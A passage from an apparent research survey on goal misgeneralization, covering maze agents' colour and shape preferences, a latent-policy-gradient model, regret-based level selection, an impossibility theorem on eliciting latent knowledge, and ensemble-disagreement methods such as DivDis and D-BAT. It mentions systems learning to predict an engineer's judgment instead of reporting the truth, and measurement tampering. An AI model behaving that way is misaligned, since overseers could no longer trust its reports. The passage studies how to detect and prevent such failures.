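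If the green channel explains an agent's choices, one choice should predict another. An agent that relies on that channel can't detect a red line, so it should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. Across the 100 agents, the preference for the green line accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference for the gem (linear regression, R² = 0.56). Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer relationship. With 1,000 levels per test, the standard error of each score is below two percentage points, so measurement noise can explain little of the remaining 44%.

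Shape probably accounts for some of the agents' behavior. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that relies on this channel and still consistently goes to the line must be responding to shape as well. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, an order that neither a single channel nor shape alone would produce.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel shows the line. These agents split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, although one would expect them to choose the line, since yellow and red lines look identical in the red channel. There is no agreed explanation for this result. Some agents may have been avoiding the green in the yellow line, since the researchers suspect from other tests that these agents treat green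 and blue lines as walls.

To look for rare outcomes, they trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the highly competent agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random movement when both lines had a single pure color, yet strongly favored purple lines. With so many scores, some unusual results will be flukes. For example, one agent's preferences among three colors were circular, but they were so close to even that the researchers attributed this to chance. Still, someone who trained ten agents would have only about a 2% chance of getting an outcome that occurs once in 512 runs.

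### How well the multi-view theory fits

The even split between red and green matches the multi-view theory's prediction for two equally strong cues. The theory also predicts that if textures make one channel stronger, more agents will use that channel.

The agents that used both channels don't fit Allen-Zhu and Li's proof as well, because in the proof a small initial lead grows until one cue has nearly all the influence. But the two cues in their model appear in different patches of the image. The red and green of a yellow line are always in the same pixels, so a filter that responds to both is useful from the start. This case resembles the two-weight linear example, in which the final mixture of cues depends on the starting weights.

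The experiment also can't show that the starting weights alone determined the outcome, because each seed changed the training levels too. Separating the two influences would require training agents with different starting weights on the same levels, and agents with the same starting weights on different levels.

### What an earlier goal leaves behind

An agent's preferences can also depend on its earlier training. Brown and Young studied this in 8 × 8 mazes, with goal objects that combined one of three colors with one of four shapes. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent further on one of eight objects. This gave 96 more agents, for a total of 108 in the main analysis. The tests added a new color and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent encountered every pair in 100 mazes.

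Although training never required these agents to choose between two objects, their choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. Among the remaining pairs, excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of cases. The feature-strength study of language models used the same kind of score, which predicted winners about as well.

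An agent's preference for a feature such as red was its average score over all objects with that feature. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color did. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, the color of the maze walls, was the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly favored diamonds.

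Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favored blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature brought reward in the second stage. Further training on the intended goal may therefore add a new preference without removing an old one.

When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier preference also limited what the agent learned next. Training on a red diamond and then on a red cross strengthened the agent's preference for red, but its preference for crosses remained much weaker than in an agent trained only on the red cross. This resembles an effect in animals that psychologists call blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

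Brown and Young note that this is consistent with gradient starvation and with loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn anything new. A general loss of plasticity can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in their comparison whose two goals had nothing in common also went through two stages of training, yet learned the new feature better.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

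Brown and Young propose predicting these effects with latent policy gradients, a model of how an agent's preferences change during training. The model replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how reward would change w.

The model describes an object by a list φ with one entry for each of ten features (four colors and six shapes). The entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The value of the object to the agent is

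v = φ · Sw.

The saliency matrix S is a table of fixed numbers that determines how quickly the agent learns each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. If the maze contains one object, the model's probability that the agent reaches it is p = σ(v). With two objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second or neither are in the ratio e^v₁ : e^v₂ : 1.

Simulated training adjusts w to increase

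J = p + τ·h(p), where h(p) = −p·log(p) − (1 − p)·log(1 − p).

The entropy h(p) is largest when p is one half, so this term keeps the simulated agent from becoming completely certain to reach the goal. The constant τ determines how strong this effect is. Differentiating J gives the direction in which training changes w:

∇J = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ.

The first factor falls to zero when v reaches 1/τ, so learning stops there. For the fitted value τ = 0.698, this happens at v = 1.43, where the simulated agent reaches the goal 81% of the time. The middle factor makes learning slow when the agent is nearly certain to reach the goal or to miss it. The last factor restricts the change to features of the goal and features linked to them through S.

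Starting from w₀, a completed stage of training therefore ends at

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀)/‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ.

Each stage moves w by the shortest route to the set of points where the current goal's value is 1/τ. The next stage starts from there.

The numerator in brackets is the goal's missing value. If an earlier stage has already given the goal some value, its other features have less to add. The fitted learning rates are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross. If we assume for simplicity that all values start at zero and that training on one feature doesn't affect the others, each stage divides the missing value among the goal's features in proportion to their learning rates.

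| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

After training on the red diamond, red alone has a value of 0.81. The red cross is then only 0.63 short of its full value, and the cross feature gains 0.42 of that, less than half of what it would have gained without the earlier training. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Reversing the order more than doubles the value of the cross. In this simplified version, the order would make no difference if the two goals had no feature in common. Brown and Young likewise saw strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

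The full model also includes the effects of features on each other. Training on crosses, for example, slightly lowers the value of rings. Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a common starting value, 57 numbers in all, to the choices of 298 agents. These were the 108 agents of the main analysis and 190 whose training mazes contained a second object that earned no reward. The table gives the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect match.

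| Model | Fitted and tested on all agents | Fitted on one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, ignoring effects between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Excluding near ties, the model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of cases. A model that adds up feature values could not get below a loss of 0.125, even with separate values for every agent. Latent policy gradients closed about 89% of the gap in loss between random guessing and that limit, without fitting any agent individually. The success on two-stage agents is more impressive, because the model was fitted only to agents with one stage of training.

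Ignoring the order of the stages hardly worsens the overall fit. This is not very surprising, because order should matter mainly when two goals share exactly one feature, and only 40 of the 108 agents in the main analysis had such a pair. The good overall fit is therefore weak evidence for the model's particular account of order. The evidence that earlier goals matter is much stronger, because using only the last stage makes the fit much worse.

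Brown and Young trained only one seed for each training history. The maze experiments with red and green lines show how much a seed can matter, so the preferences of a single agent, such as the one trained on the red diamond, could be partly due to chance. The averages over many histories are more reliable. The study also covers only one kind of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages of training. Brown and Young suggest that much longer training might reduce the influence of early goals and easy features.

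### Color, shape and the size of the object

The maze studies appear to disagree about whether agents prefer color or shape, but their mazes differ greatly in how visible shape is. Langosco and colleagues' agent seemed to go by color, while Brown and Young found that shape was stronger on average. In Langosco and colleagues' largest mazes, the line and the gem shrank to between one and four colored pixels, if they were visible at all, so the agent could learn little about their shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, every object occupied a square of 16 × 16 pixels.

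Whether an agent trained on a colored shape follows its color or its shape also depends on the particular color and shape. The fitted learning rates are 8.9 for the cross and 6.1 for both the plus sign and the ring, but only 3.5 for the diamond, below blue (4.8) and red (4.5). The comparison also depends on the image-processing network, and Brown and Young expect the general advantage of shape to reflect the one they used.

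The experiments with separate channels also show that what people see as one color can be two cues for a network. A test that compares yellow gems with red lines therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that prefers yellow from one that relies on the green channel, although the two would behave differently toward a green object.

### Choosing levels by regret

A designer can also change which levels an agent trains on. Suppose the intended goal is to reach some cheese, which is in the corner of the maze in 99.9% of training levels. Suppose also that an agent that always goes to the corner earns a reward of 1 in those levels and 0 in the rest. Its average reward is then 0.001 below the best possible. Training never finds a perfectly optimal agent, and if it can end with any agent whose average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can end with this one.

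Regret is the difference between the best possible result in a particular level and the agent's own result:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In levels with the cheese elsewhere, the agent that goes to the corner has a regret of 1, however rare those levels are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* therefore proposes training the agent to minimize its worst-case regret rather than maximize its average reward. A second program, the adversary, chooses the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those.

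The paper proves a theorem about each objective. Let α and β be the shares of proxy-distinguishing levels in training and deployment, and let ε be the tolerance of training. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in every distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than C. If α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average reward in training, yet pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and loses more than βC there. The proof uses a policy that always follows the proxy. This policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α.

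The theorem for regret guarantees that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable value comes within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever mixture of levels it meets there. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that can see the whole level can respond optimally to each one. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a worst-case regret of at most ε, and its regret in deployment can't be higher, because the adversary could have chosen the same mixture of levels.

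The theorem for average reward shows only that goal misgeneralization is possible. It doesn't account for which policies gradient descent tends to find, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The adversary must be able to produce levels that expose the proxy, and the reward must be correct in those levels, though the designers don't need to know what the proxy is.

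The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two levels look the same at first but require opposite choices. No policy can do well in both, so some regret is unavoidable. Minimizing worst-case regret then doesn't push the agent's regret on other levels below that amount, so the possible loss in deployment grows.

If the adversary chose the levels where the agent earns least, it would choose mazes in which the cheese is walled off. The agent would learn nothing from these mazes because every policy earns zero there. In the researchers' experiments, agents trained this way did not become competent in any kind of level. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in an impossible level.

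### Tests in three mazes

The researchers tested the idea in three mazes with planted proxies. In ordinary levels, the cheese is in the top left corner in the first maze and on a dish in the second. In the third maze, ordinary levels contain 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels contain 10 keys and 3 chests. Standard training draws levels at random, with a fixed share of distinguishing levels that the researchers set between 0.001% and 10%. The table shows roughly how large that share had to be for standard training to produce the intended behavior.

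| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents were still competent in ordinary levels and pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones. In CoinRun, a share of 2% had already helped greatly, so the necessary share depends on the task. The necessary share can also amount to a very large number of examples. With the paper's settings, a run in the corner maze draws about 1.6 million levels. At a share of 1%, around 16,000 of them have the cheese away from the corner, and standard training still failed.

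The researchers compared standard training with two methods that choose levels by regret. The first, PLR, draws random levels, keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on those. The second, ACCEL, also edits copies of its training levels, for instance by moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could produce more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

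Both methods need an estimate of the best possible result in each level. As a practical estimate, the researchers used the highest reward that any version of the agent had earned in that level so far. They also tried an ideal estimate, the true maximum, which they got from a program that solves each maze.

In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced the intended behavior when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with the true maximum did well in all three mazes at every share above zero, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The adversary selected the distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would have, as the theory predicts.

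The practical estimate was much less reliable. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training. An agent is unlikely to open all three chests quickly by chance, so the highest reward it has earned in a level may be well below the true maximum. For example, if the agent has never opened more than one of three chests, its estimated regret is close to zero while its actual regret is about two chests. The adversary then does not select the levels that would correct the agent. ACCEL's ability to multiply levels seems to have made this worse by filling the training set with other levels whose estimates were misleadingly high.

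Even agents that did well on average could fail when the cheese was in particular positions. The researchers tested one agent from each kind of training run in the corner maze on 122 levels that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with the better methods generally failed at fewer positions. An average over random levels would make these failures easy to miss.

When training contained no distinguishing levels, the standard edits could not help because there were none to multiply. ACCEL did prevent goal misgeneralization in this case once the researchers allowed edits that move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. But the designer has to choose which kinds of edits to allow and might not think of moving the cheese, so the method doesn't entirely remove the need to anticipate how the cues could stop occurring together. ACCEL also takes about twice as much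 computing time as standard training.

### When no training setting separates the goals

If the designers can't produce a single distinguishing level, training can't guarantee the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves this under three assumptions, where U is the intended goal and Ũ is another goal, both written as functions that assign a value to each outcome:

- In every training setting, exactly the same policies are optimal for U and for Ũ.
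- In at least one other setting, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by the standard of U.
- The training procedure may produce any agent that behaves optimally in all the training settings.

The procedure may then produce an agent that competently pursues Ũ in new settings. The proof uses an agent that behaves optimally for Ũ everywhere. By the first assumption, this agent also behaves optimally for U in every training setting. Training may therefore produce it, by the third assumption. By the second, it fails badly at U in some setting outside training.

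The theorem depends most on its third assumption, that the training procedure is indifferent between two agents. By the paper's definition, this means that, for all the developers know, training might produce either. Gradient descent is far from indifferent. It favors strong cues over weak ones and simple rules over complicated ones, and an agent's earlier goals influence its later ones. If developers knew that these tendencies favored the intended goal in their case, the theorem wouldn't apply. In many of the experiments, though, these tendencies favored the proxy.

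The first assumption is also strict, since a single training level in which the optimal policies differ violates it. In practice, adding one such level may not prevent misgeneralization, because standard training failed in the corner maze even with thousands of them. The theorem for average reward covers this situation because it allows for imperfect training and a small share of these levels.

The paper's main application is honesty. Suppose a system is trained to say whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" then have the same optimal answers throughout training, but they differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. If training does not favor any one of the agents that do equally well, it may produce one that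 predicts the engineer's judgment instead of reporting its own. A companion theorem shows that if the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, every fully capable system will learn to reproduce them. This is not goal misgeneralization, because the fault is in the feedback.

Choosing levels by regret would not solve the engineer's problem, because the engineer can't label subtly flawed code correctly. When ACCEL moves the cheese in the maze, the reward program still has the cheese's location. An adversary could write code with subtle flaws, but the engineer would have no reliable reward for those examples, which are the ones that would separate the two goals. The impossibility result applies to training that relies only on feedback about the system's behavior. It doesn't rule out that developers could do better with information about what happens inside the network.

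## Tests of disagreement between models as a detection method

Designers who can't list the cues in their training data can still look for inputs on which several trained models disagree. Models that fit the data using different cues give different answers when those cues conflict, so disagreement reveals inputs whose correct answer the training data don't determine. A person can then decide what the answer should be.

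Finding such inputs only detects the ambiguity. To identify the intended cue, the designers need information from outside the training data, such as a person's answer to one of these inputs. They must then correct the model.

### When plain retraining is enough

The simplest version of the test trains the same model several times with different seeds. Suppose that each of L models follows the proxy with probability q and the intended cue otherwise, independently of the others. If the two cues conflict, all L models give the same answer with probability

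q^L + (1 − q)^L.

| Chance that a model follows the proxy (q) | Chance that five models all agree | Models needed for a 95% chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 299 |

A handful of models is enough to detect ambiguity when the cues are about equally easy to learn. But when nearly every run learns to rely on the same cue, agreement between five models is very weak evidence that the data are unambiguous. The formula also gives the same result for q = 0.01 and q = 0.99, so agreement doesn't show whether the models all follow the proxy or the intended cue.

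More test inputs don't improve these odds, because every clear conflict between the cues produces disagreement if the set contains models of both kinds, and none does otherwise. The maze agents split about evenly between red and green lines, so a few seeds would have revealed that ambiguity. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on stacked digits and photographs all relied on the digit, so they would not have disagreed. A lie detector may be closer to this second case, since lying was one of the weakest features in the feature-strength study.

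The calculation also assumes that the models are independent, but researchers often fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model, and the copies share its tendencies. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* examines reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Reward models that performed alike on familiar data gave very different rewards to the outputs of language models in training. The behavior of the resulting language models depended heavily on the pretraining seed, which all copies of a single pretrained model share.

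The method also produces false alarms, because models disagree about ordinary inputs that are blurry or hard to classify. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs contain a conflict between the cues. If the models disagree on all 100 and on 5% of the rest, the method flags 595 inputs, and only 17% of them contain a conflict. A reviewer would spend most of their time on inputs that have nothing to do with which cue the models use.

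A statistical test can limit the rate of false alarms in advance. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a test that uses classifiers trained to label familiar data correctly and to disagree on new data. When the new data comes from the same distribution as the familiar data, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm for about one in twenty sets of inputs. However, the test checks a set of inputs as a whole, so someone still has to find the ones that matter.

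### Heads that must give independent answers

If one cue is much easier than the other, researchers can force the models apart. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis, which trains one network with several heads. Each head is a separate final layer with its own answers. The method uses labeled training data and a second set of inputs, without labels, in which the cues sometimes conflict. Training minimizes

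Σᵢ L_label(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is head i and the two λs set the weight of the added terms. The first term is the usual loss on the labeled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabeled inputs:

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) · log[p(a, b)/(p(a) · p(b))].

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabeled inputs for which head i answers a and head j answers b, p(a) is the share for which head i answers a, and p(b) is the share for which head j answers b. The sum is zero when one head's answers give no information about the other's. A head could make the sum zero by giving every unlabeled input the same answer, so the third term keeps the share of each answer close to an expected value, usually its share in the training labels.

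Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximal disagreement because a head that always contradicts another still relies on the same cue.

In the running example, the labeled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose the unlabeled pictures are split equally among the four combinations of animal and background.

| Unlabeled picture | Head that uses the animal | Head that uses the background |
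|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow |
| Cow on sand | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass | Camel | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel |

If both heads use the background, their answers always match. Half of the pairs are "cow, cow" and half are "camel, camel", which gives a mutual information of log 2, or 0.69. If one head uses the animal instead, each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time, and the mutual information is zero. Both arrangements fit the labeled pictures perfectly, so only the second term distinguishes them, and it is lower when the heads use different cues.

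DivDis then ranks the unlabeled pictures by how much the heads' answers differ and obtains labels for the top few. If one of these shows a cow on sand, the label "cow" selects the head that uses the animal. A label for a cow on grass would not help choose between the heads, because both already answer correctly.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a version of Waterbirds in which every labeled picture shows a bird on its usual background. The table gives the lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background. Each result uses two heads or models.

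| Method | Worst-combination accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of ordinary models | 34.8% |
| Ordinary models, better one chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The middle row shows that labels for choosing between models help very little if no model follows the intended cue. With diverse heads, a few labels are enough. DivDis with 4 labels did better than last-layer retraining and one other method did with 128. On stacked digits and photographs, it reached more than 75% accuracy, while the competing methods stayed at chance.

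DivDis had mixed results on other data. On images of tissue from a hospital that was absent from the labeled data, it detected tumors with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method. No one had planted a cue in these images, so the improvement doesn't show which cues the heads had separated. On the celebrity portraits, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of only 55.0%. A competing method, JTT, reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it for the worst group, but only 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

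### A second model that contradicts the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another. In their method, D-BAT, the first model learns in the usual way. The second minimizes its loss on the labeled data plus a multiple of the following penalty, which it incurs on each unlabeled input:

A = −log(p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0)).

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first model assigns to class 0, and so on. The sum in brackets is the probability that the two models would disagree if each drew its answer at random with these probabilities. Suppose the first model assigns 99% to class 1. The penalty is 3.9 if the second model does the same, 0.69 if it assigns 50% to each class, and 0.02 if it assigns 99% to class 0. D-BAT favors models whose predictions on the unlabeled inputs are completely opposed, while DivDis favors models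 whose predictions are independent.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works for two redundant cues such as color and shape. If the first model follows only color, and the unlabeled inputs evenly cover the combinations that are missing from training, the second model will follow only shape.

They then trained pairs of models on images with an easy and a hard cue. The table gives test accuracy when only the hard cue matches the label.

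| Training images | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabeled images like the test images | D-BAT, unlabeled images of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit with clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit with a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

The last figure for colored digits comes from an easier task with five digits instead of ten, on which ordinary training reached 27.1%. In the last row, much of the benefit disappeared when the unlabeled images showed animals and other objects instead of cars and trucks. Every D-BAT figure is for the model in each pair with the higher validation accuracy, and choosing that model requires validation data in which the cues predict different labels.

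When models disagree, averaging their predictions lowers the ensemble's confidence, which can serve as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on CIFAR-100 pictures. Ordinary ensembles often assigned more than 90% probability to one of the five classes, while D-BAT ensembles usually assigned less than 70% to their top class. On the familiar classes, D-BAT ensembles were 91.2% accurate, compared with 92.0% for ordinary ensembles. But D-BAT training had used the other five CIFAR-10 classes as unlabeled examples, so these ensembles had already seen objects outside the five classes they were trained to label.

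The second model can also avoid the penalty without learning the other cue. If the unlabeled pictures are darker than the labeled ones, for instance, it can use the first model's cue on bright pictures and reverse it on dark ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling the two sets of data apart is easier than learning a different cue.

### Models that respond to different parts of the input

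Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, compare how models respond to small changes in the input instead of comparing their answers. A model's input gradient, ∇ₓf, lists how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Their independence objective adds a penalty for each pair of models:

cos²(∇ₓf₁, ∇ₓf₂) = (∇ₓf₁ · ∇ₓf₂)²/(‖∇ₓf₁‖² · ‖∇ₓf₂‖²).

If one model outputs x₁ and the other x₂, their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the penalty is 0. If both output x₁, the penalty is 1. If one outputs x₁ and the other x₁ + x₂, the penalty is 0.5.

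An image has so many pixels that models can satisfy this objective by each relying on a few isolated ones. A second penalty discourages this:

‖proj(∇ₓf) − ∇ₓf‖².

It measures how far the gradient is from its projection onto the directions in which real images vary. Teney and colleagues estimate these directions from unlabeled images.

The method was tested on collages of four tiles showing a digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Any one tile was enough to predict the label. An ordinary network learned only the digit. For each tile, the table gives the accuracy of the best of eight models after a further training step without the penalties.

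| Tile | Teney and colleagues' method | Training directly on that tile's task |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 67.4% | 68.6% |

This is strong evidence that the eight models together had learned all four cues. But the researchers chose the best model for each tile by its test accuracy, so the result doesn't show that a designer could have picked the right one.

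Choosing among the models was difficult for the hospital images because the best model for one new hospital was typically not the best for another. Labels for 1% of a new hospital's images, fewer than a thousand, were enough to rank the models almost perfectly. Teney and colleagues also suggest that the number of independent models that can fit the same data could indicate how ambiguous the data are, but they leave testing this to future work.

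### Dependence on the unlabeled data

DivDis and D-BAT both need unlabeled inputs on which the cues conflict. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied the share of such inputs using images of stacked digits and photographs. D-BAT worked best when the cues conflicted in every unlabeled image, and DivDis when they conflicted in half. At other shares, accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower. As the share fell toward zero, the accuracy of both methods approached chance.

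The cows and camels help explain why. If a share c of the unlabeled pictures contains a conflict and both animals are equally common, the mutual information between the head that uses the animal and the head that uses the background is

log 2 + c · log c + (1 − c) · log(1 − c).

| Share of conflicts (c) | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

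When every unlabeled picture contains a conflict, two heads that follow different cues always disagree, and the penalty is as high as for two identical heads. The penalty is lower if the second head mixes the cues and disagrees with the first on half of the pictures. Benoit and colleagues proved a similar result for points in a square, using a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after another. When the unlabeled data contained only conflicts, the second classifier's boundary lay halfway between the two cues. When half of the inputs were conflicts, D-BAT's second classifier reversed the proxy, because D-BAT's penalty also favors contradicting the first model where that model is right.

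A designer needs to know both the true labels and the proxy to measure the share of conflicts. Conflicts are probably rare in ordinary data, which is the worst case for both methods. When 1% of examples are conflicts, separating the cues lowers the DivDis penalty only from 0.69 to 0.64, so the penalty provides a weak training signal for separating them.

Adding more heads or models didn't solve the problem. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement beyond two, and DivDis got worse with 64 heads. They also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. For n unlabeled inputs and two possible labels, there is a set of 2n − 1 classifiers in which any two agree on at most half of the inputs, yet none is right on more than half.

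In practice, the methods therefore depend on which cues a network learns easily. Switching from the best to the second-best pretrained network reduced accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best network also depended on the unlabeled data. With one set of unlabeled images, D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy with a simple fully connected network and 56.7% with a ResNet-18. With another set, it reached 55.4% with the fully connected network and 77.0% with the ResNet-18.

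Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, train models to disagree at ImageNet scale without collecting a separate unlabeled set. But if two cues are perfectly redundant in the training images, those images contain no conflicts that the models could use to tell the cues apart.

### Generated conflicts

Another option is to generate images with the missing combinations of cues. A diffusion model creates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on images whose cues always occurred together. The models still generated new combinations, such as a shape in a color it never had in training.

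The researchers then trained ensembles of 100 networks, penalizing the networks in each ensemble for agreeing on the generated images. They counted a network as following whichever cue it predicted most accurately when the cues conflicted. The table shows accuracy on images like those in training.

| Penalty | Colored shapes: networks that follow color | Accuracy | Faces: networks that follow ethnicity | Accuracy |
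|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.1% |
| Adapted from DivDis | 94% | 90.4% | 98% | 88.6% |
| Based on distance between outputs (L1) | 79% | 67.6% | 62% | 65.5% |
| Based on KL divergence | 75% | 61.8% | 54% | 58.8% |

The penalties that moved the most networks away from the main cue also reduced accuracy the most. On the two-class faces task, these networks averaged 58.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so many of them had learned little about any cue. The count still assigns each network to the cue it predicts best, so it probably overstates how many had learned a cue other than the main one. Real images with uncorrelated cues produced similar diversity and losses of accuracy. The generated images were therefore a reasonable substitute, and the main weakness was in the penalties.

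### Disagreement about an agent's goal

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the coin game. After training an agent on the usual levels, they let it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, for 50 steps each and without reward. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right end of the level and one for getting the coin.

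The agent could then show a person a typical high-scoring image for each function. The person chose the coin, which gave the agent a single bit of information. The agent then trained on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen function as its reward, and the researchers tested it on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that always moves right | 55.50% |
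| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, with the person's choice | 71.70% |

An agent that pursued both candidate goals achieved half of the improvement over ordinary training without any human decision. The other half came from having a person choose the right goal. Even then, the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. It may have lacked the skill to reach some coins, or the learned reward function may have been inaccurate.

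This result is promising, but the conditions were favorable because nearly every level the agent explored contained a conflict, which is rarely true of ordinary data. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check why it separated the coin from the right end rather than, for instance, the wall from the direction of travel. Armstrong and colleagues also give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often ACE would prompt a person to choose between goals when nothing important had changed.

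Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a method that trains classifiers to disagree confidently on only some of the unlabeled inputs. This should suit data in which cues conflict on only a minority of inputs. They tested it on image and language benchmarks with perfectly predictive proxies and report an early result on measurement tampering, in which a system manipulates the measurements meant to show whether it succeeded.

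Measuring a single agent's uncertainty would take less compute than measuring disagreement between several models. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested uncertainty as a signal in CoinRun. Whenever the agent seemed uncertain, a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, chose the action. The researchers set the threshold for uncertainty on ordinary levels, for example so that 20% of steps there would exceed it, which fixed the false-alarm rate in advance. On new levels where the coin had moved, however, the agent asked for help on nearly the same share of steps.

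The agent also asked at the wrong time, usually at the right wall after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five measures of uncertainty about actions, and about as well as a detector for unusual observations.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the new levels to decide when to ask. One received the game images, and it asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer, and it asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, often near ledges. This suggests that the agent's later layers contained little usable information about the coin. If so, no measure based on those layers can flag a misplaced coin. Mini and colleagues' maze study had left open whether a network trained with perfectly redundant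 cues represents the intended cue, and this result is indirect evidence that it may not.

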